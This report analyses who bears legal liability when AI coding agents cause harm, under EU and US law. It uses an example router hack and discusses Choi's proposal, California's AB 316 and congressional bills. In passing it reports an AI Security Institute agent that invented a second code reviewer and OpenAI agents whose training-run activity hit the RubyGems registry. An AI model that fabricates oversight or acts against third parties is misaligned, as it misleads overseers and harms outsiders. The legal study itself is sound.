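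BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, criticised the proposal in 2022 for the burden it left on victims. Ursula Pachl, its deputy head at the time, argued that consumers would find it practically impossible to prove fault in an opaque AI system. BEUC also wanted the product liability rules to go further and make companies disprove a defect. According to the directive's preamble, completely reversing the burden of proof would upset the fair division of risk between companies and claimants. The presumptions are a reasonable compromise for a household with one damaged computer, if judges use them. But a consumer still has to pay for a lawyer before a court orders disclosure, which may not be worthwhile for a claim of 3,000 euros.

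Without the AI Liability Directive, the firm has to rely on its contract with whoever sold it the router, or on national fault law. The contract may limit the seller's liability, and fault law differs between countries. German law, for instance, generally does not compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness, while French law has no such general bar. The firm could argue that the router maker was at fault for failing to check the library as the Cyber Resilience Act requires. It is still unclear whether national courts will let private parties base damages claims on those duties.

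Liability for commercial agents has a similar gap. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves the customer to bear the losses of its AI agent.

Some politicians still want AI liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist groups disagree about bringing back the withdrawn rules. A Green member compared AI to a phone charger, saying that when one explodes in a house, "we never call it innovative". The comparison supports strict liability in general, but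 the new directive already gives the charger's owner that protection. The directive provides no remedy for businesses or for purely financial losses.

Jahangir adds that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for an agent during testing, before any company sells it. RubyGems could not have used the new directive against OpenAI, even if the directive had applied in May. OpenAI described the agents' activity as part of a training run, and a company has a defence if it has not placed a product on the market. The directive also allows only natural persons to claim compensation, and the registry is run by an organisation.

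## United States law: disclaimers, negligence and proposals for reform

A European household whose router lets in an attacker can claim compensation from the router's maker without proving fault. The United States has no comparable federal law for software. Victims there rely on contract law if they have an agreement with the company, and otherwise on tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for harm. Tort law is mostly state law, and judges made much of it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* recounts how attempts to legislate general liability for software developers have mostly faltered. Tort law still applies whether or not legislators act.

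Suppose the router's buyers live in California, and the attack costs the household $3,000 in lost files and the small firm $200,000 in lost business.

### Whom the disclaimer binds

American courts usually enforce software disclaimers, even in standard forms that customers cannot negotiate, as Musser found in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025). In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence can be enforceable even though no money changes hands. A licence binds only those who accept it, but the router maker accepted the library's licence by copying the code. The maker would therefore struggle to recover its losses from the volunteer who merged the agent's fix.

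The household and the firm never saw that licence, and a contract does not normally remove a third party's right to sue, so the volunteer needs some other defence against them. The router maker will have its own terms of sale, which probably exclude lost data and lost trade. Sellers can generally exclude such losses unless a court finds the exclusion unconscionable, which is more likely if a consumer suffers bodily injury.

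Disclaimers protect careless people better than malicious ones. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from liability for future gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), it held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury either. Marak Squires, who sabotaged the colors package, could therefore have had trouble relying on the disclaimer in its licence in California, while a volunteer who honestly merged a bad fix would not.

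### A volunteer's duty to strangers

To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. People generally owe this duty when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, even if they work for free. If the compression library ran in a medical device and its failure injured a patient, the volunteer could not defeat the claim merely by showing that he or she had given the code away.

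Musser cites cases in which courts accepted that faulty software could support a claim for physical injury. In one, a heart monitor burned a patient's heart. In another, a truck stalled in an intersection because of a chip in its fuel system. The defendants were companies that sold equipment, so these cases give little indication of how a court would treat the unpaid developer of a component.

The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields individuals who volunteer for a non-profit organisation or a government body from liability, unless their conduct is grossly negligent or worse. A maintainer whose project belongs to a foundation might qualify, although the foundation itself would not. The act does not protect the volunteer in the router example, who works alone.

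### Losses that are only financial

The economic loss rule is a larger obstacle for victims. It generally bars negligence claims for financial loss that does not result from physical injury or property damage. According to Musser, the rule prevents a single mistake from creating unlimited liability to strangers and makes buyers and sellers settle the risk in their contracts.

The leading case on buyers and sellers is *East River* (1986), about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the ships' operators could not use tort law to recover repair costs and lost income. The *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) involved parties with no contract between them. Local businesses had lost customers when thousands of residents moved away from a leaking gas storage facility, and California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover the lost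 income in negligence. The firm that lost business because of the router is in a similar position.

The household might do better by arguing that its files were property. But Musser counts accidental data deletion as purely economic harm, and a court that agreed would reject the claim. In *Smith v. Intel* (2024), customers complained that a security patch slowed their processors by up to half. A federal court in California dismissed their negligence claims because it did not regard damage to the computers as separate from damage to the processors inside them. The household's files are easier to separate from the router, provided the court accepts that data can be property.

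State rules differ enough to affect the result. In 2014, a federal court hearing claims from victims of a data breach at the retailer Target examined the rule in 11 states and found that it did not automatically bar the claims in six of them. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue a gross negligence claim against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had grounded thousands of flights, although CrowdStrike had argued that the dispute belonged in contract law. Delta's case was unusually strong, however, because Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error.

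### Products and criminals

A business that sells a defective product can be liable for physical injury or property damage even if it was not careless. A router is clearly a product, but courts disagree about software on its own. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers who relied on a mushroom guide needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the guide was not a product, though it suggested that software might be one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A claim about a memory check is closer to a claim about design. The volunteer would probably escape this kind of liability anyway, because it applies to people in the business of selling.

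Defendants can also blame the attacker. Courts seldom require anyone to guard against a stranger's crimes, and when they do, they look closely at whether the crime was foreseeable. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord was liable for an assault on a tenant because it knew about a series of assaults in the building and had still stopped employing a doorman. Few maintainers have such specific warning of an attack.

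But a crime does not normally break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Programmers check memory limits partly to keep attackers out, so neither the volunteer nor the router maker could avoid liability just because an attacker was involved.

Victims cannot avoid these obstacles by suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. The Act lets some victims sue hackers but expressly excludes claims for negligently designed hardware, software or firmware.

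### The operator's own negligence

When an employee carelessly injures someone at work, the employer normally has to pay, even if it supervised the employee well. This rule comes from agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. A coding agent is not an agent under this law, because an agent must be a person or an organisation. The *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge let job applicants argue that an AI supplier was the employers' agent, but the alleged agent was the company, not its software.

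A claimant must therefore show that the operator was careless. This can favour companies that replace programmers with agents. An employer would automatically be liable if a junior programmer carelessly loosened the memory check, but if an agent made the same mistake, the employer would be liable only if it or its staff had chosen, instructed or supervised the agent badly. The economic loss rule could still defeat either claim.

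Courts sometimes decide what reasonable care requires with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Someone is careless if a precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing the compression fix with hostile archives costs $400 and that one in 500 such fixes leads to an attack if untested. If the household's $3,000 is the only loss that counts, the expected harm is $6 and skipping the test looks reasonable. If the firm's $200,000 counts as well, the expected harm is $406. If an attack would hit 1,000 such households, the expected harm is $6,000. An operator who considers only one victim will therefore test too little, and excluding financial losses can weaken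 the case for testing.

An operator cannot excuse poor supervision by saying that its agent sends too many fixes to check, because more fixes create more chances of harm as well as more work. The operator could fairly argue that the project also reviewed the change, and a court might then divide responsibility between them.

Deceit by an agent is harder to fit into these rules. The economic loss rule does not bar claims for fraud, but fraud requires a person who intends to deceive. Nobody at the UK's AI Security Institute intended its agent to invent a second reviewer. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending negligence law to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That could cover the invented reviewer, but probably not the loosened memory check, which was an ordinary mistake.

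### The provider's terms and California's AB 316

Model providers usually offer their services without a warranty, make customers responsible for checking the output, and cap the compensation they will pay. These terms can prevent an operator from passing its losses on to the provider. They do not bind the household, which never accepted them. Some terms also require business customers to cover outsiders' claims against the provider, so an operator could pay for the provider's liability as well as its own.

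California's AB 316, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, removes one defence that operators and providers might use. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

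Californians already had a duty to take ordinary care, as an analysis for the California Legislature (2025) notes, and AB 316 adds no new duty. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. An operator may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but may still argue that it could not have foreseen the agent changing a memory check. Much of the evidence for these two arguments will be the same.

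AB 316 still helps with the problem that an operator might reduce its liability by supervising less. An operator that let an agent act freely now has to defend that choice. The router maker may fall outside AB 316, because selling a product that contains agent-written code is not obviously the same as using AI. Blaming the agent would do little for its defense anyway, because it is responsible for its own choice of components.

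### The router example in California

| Party | Household's $3,000 | Firm's $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Router maker | Possible if the files count as property and its terms do not exclude the loss | Unlikely in tort; a contract claim depends on the maker's terms |
| Volunteer | Possible in theory, but the household must show carelessness and property damage | Very unlikely because of the economic loss rule |
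| Foundation, if there is one | Only if its own carelessness contributed | Very unlikely |
| Operator | Possible if it supervised the agent badly; AB 316 removes one excuse | Very unlikely because of the economic loss rule |
| Model provider | Difficult: one bad fix does not show that the agent was defective | Very unlikely |
| Attacker | Liable, if found | Liable, if found |

The router maker is the best defendant because it sold a product and is easy to find. But the household might spend more than $3,000 on an expert to prove the defect. A class action could spread that cost over many buyers, unless the maker's terms require each of them to arbitrate alone.

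A regulator may act where victims cannot afford to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the router maker D-Link in 2017 over poor security. A 2019 settlement required D-Link to set up a security programme and submit to outside assessments for ten years. The settlement may have made later routers safer, but it did not compensate anyone.

### Choi's case for liability on donated code

Almost no one who writes about software liability wants to hold open-source volunteers liable for careless mistakes. Musser cites a survey of 123 articles, none of which endorsed doing so. Choi (2025) argues in *Tainted Source Code* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) that volunteers should be liable, because the law has never fully excused people who give away dangerous things.

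Charities once had broader protection. Massachusetts exempted them from tort claims in 1876 and about forty states followed, but most abandoned the exemption from the 1940s onward. Courts concluded that charitable work did not excuse injuring people, and insurance had become easier to buy. Legislatures later worried that the risk of lawsuits would discourage food donations. Under a 1996 federal law, people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith are liable only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

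Blood could carry infections that no test reliably detected, but hospitals could not do without it. Nearly every state therefore protected blood banks from being held liable when they were not at fault, though patients could still sue them for negligence. Choi sees this as evidence that a society can value donations highly and still expect donors, or those who handle the donations, to take care.

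Choi would make code donors liable for negligence, but under a more lenient test than usual. A court could ask whether donors had followed the customs of their profession, or hold them liable only for gross negligence. Hosting services such as GitHub, which Choi calls "code banks", would also have duties, which might include verifying contributors' identities, scanning code for flaws, and requiring a second maintainer for critical projects. Academic code would be exempt if researchers kept it on separate platforms. In a later essay, *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi applies the same reasoning to AI models that companies release for free.

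The comparison with food and blood works best for hidden dangers. A household can't inspect a library inside its router, just as a patient can't inspect donated blood. The comparison works less well for the router maker, an expert business that chose the library and could have tested it. Code can also spread much further than blood, because one faulty line can reach millions of devices, while a bag of blood reaches one or a few patients.

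The comparison also does not overcome the economic loss rule. Bad food and infected blood physically injure people, while most software flaws cause losses of money or data. Choi's history therefore supports a claim by someone whose heart monitor failed, but not the firm's claim for $200,000. A legislature would have to change that rule for software to allow the firm's claim.

### Whether liability would drive volunteers away

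The main objection to Choi's proposal is that people will stop giving code away if a mistake can cost them their savings. Choi answers that open source needed more contributors when it was young, but now has too much poor code and too few skilled maintainers. Some risk of liability might discourage careless amateurs and encourage serious maintainers to work more professionally. The lenient test would protect people who make honest mistakes, and hosting services would bear much of the burden.

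Agents strengthen the first part of this answer because they let people submit far more code than maintainers can review, and losing some of those submissions would do little harm. But the threat of a lawsuit would also affect maintainers, and Choi agrees that there are too few of them. Lasse Collin was not grossly negligent in trusting Jia Tan, but he might have needed a lawyer to prove it. A careless operator using an anonymous account would have less to fear, because they might never be identified.

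The history Choi recounts gives the objection some support, because it shows that people can fear liability even when the risk is tiny. A 2006 study found no recorded lawsuit against a food donor, but before the federal law passed, Walmart had been reluctant to donate because it feared being sued.

Choi also argues that maintainers can often prevent harm most easily because they know best how their code works and fails. This is less convincing when an agent wrote the code and the maintainer only judged it plausible. The agent's operator can more easily prevent the harm by limiting what the agent changes and how much it submits. Holding operators liable for gross negligence when they send strangers code they haven't read would keep much of the benefit of Choi's proposal without exposing volunteer reviewers to liability. This rule would also need some version of Choi's identity checks so that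 victims can find the operator to sue.

### Final vendors, safe harbours and insurance

In 2020, Congress's Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed making the company that assembles the final product liable for harm from known flaws it had not fixed. Under the draft law, a company would meet its duty by releasing a fix within 90 days of learning about a flaw. Victims could recover for injury, property damage and economic losses above $75,000, up to 15% of the company's annual revenue.

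The firm's $200,000 would pass that threshold, but neither victim would get anything if the router maker first learned of the flaw from the attack and repaired it in time. The draft also covers only flaws that attackers can exploit, so the router maker would owe nothing under it if the agent's mistake had wiped the files without an attacker.

Musser doubts that the cap would protect companies, because it seems to apply to each lawsuit separately. SolarWinds, a software company that hackers breached in 2020, counted 425 of the 500 largest US companies among its customers. If each won the maximum, SolarWinds would owe 6,375% of its annual revenue. Musser would instead let only customers with a contract, or something close to one, sue for financial loss, and would judge developers by the standards used for other professionals. The firm might then have a claim against the router maker, while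 the volunteer would be safe because nobody bought anything from them.

A vendor rule is practical because victims know whom to sue and the vendor can raise its prices to cover the risk. Choi objects that vendors cannot inspect everything they use. That is a good reason not to expect perfection, but a company that earns money from a library can at least test the parts that outsiders can reach.

Safe harbours protect companies that follow recognised good practice. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some data-breach claims if they follow an established security framework. A similar rule for operators could require human review, suitable tests and stored logs. But operators can meet such requirements without making the code safer. Nx, for example, required a person to approve every change, and the faulty workflow still got through.

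Insurance could compensate victims, and it could give operators a reason to be careful if insurers charged more for unsupervised agents. But software failures can affect many customers at once. Suppose an attack hits 1% of a million routers and each affected household loses $3,000. The losses total $30 million, or $30 for every router sold. An insurer that expected only a few scattered claims could go bankrupt.

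A compensation fund could spread this cost more widely and pay victims without asking who was at fault. The United States already runs one for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose. A levy on connected devices could finance a similar fund for software, and the household would not have to identify the agent's operator. Because a flat levy would charge careful manufacturers as much as careless ones, the fund would need the power to recover money from whoever had been careless.

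### The federal supplier attestation

The federal government tried to improve software security through its own purchasing. An executive order of May 2021 led to a form on which suppliers attested that they followed secure development practices, including tracking the origin of third-party components as far as feasible. Unlike the attestations that registries publish, the form was a company's statement about its own conduct.

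In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to prepare stricter rules that would also have required suppliers to submit evidence for the government to check. President Trump cancelled those plans by order in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the policy that had made the form compulsory. Agencies now decide what assurance they need and can still ask for the form.

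A company that lies to a federal customer about its security still risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. In July 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such allegations. The money goes to the government and to any whistleblower who brought the case, so the attestation never offered the household compensation. It did give suppliers a reason to know what was in their products, but making it optional has weakened that reason.

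### Bills in Congress

Several proposals from late 2026 would do more for people harmed by agents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including AB 316. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm.

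Three members of the House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), the act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and states could adopt stronger protections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft followed in early December, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

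Such a rule would fit the RubyGems attack well, because the registry had no contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI says it had given its agents benign tasks. Product liability fits less well. Lawfare explains that it generally applies only after a company has released a product, and these agents were still in training.

Such a rule is harder to apply to the compression fix. The model provider would be the developer, but the agent did what its operator asked, a maintainer accepted the result, and an attacker did the damage months later. A court would have to decide whether a faulty patch counts as an action "against" people who later buy a router. If it does, the provider could owe compensation for mistakes in any library its model has edited. Otherwise, the household and the firm would be no better off than they are now.
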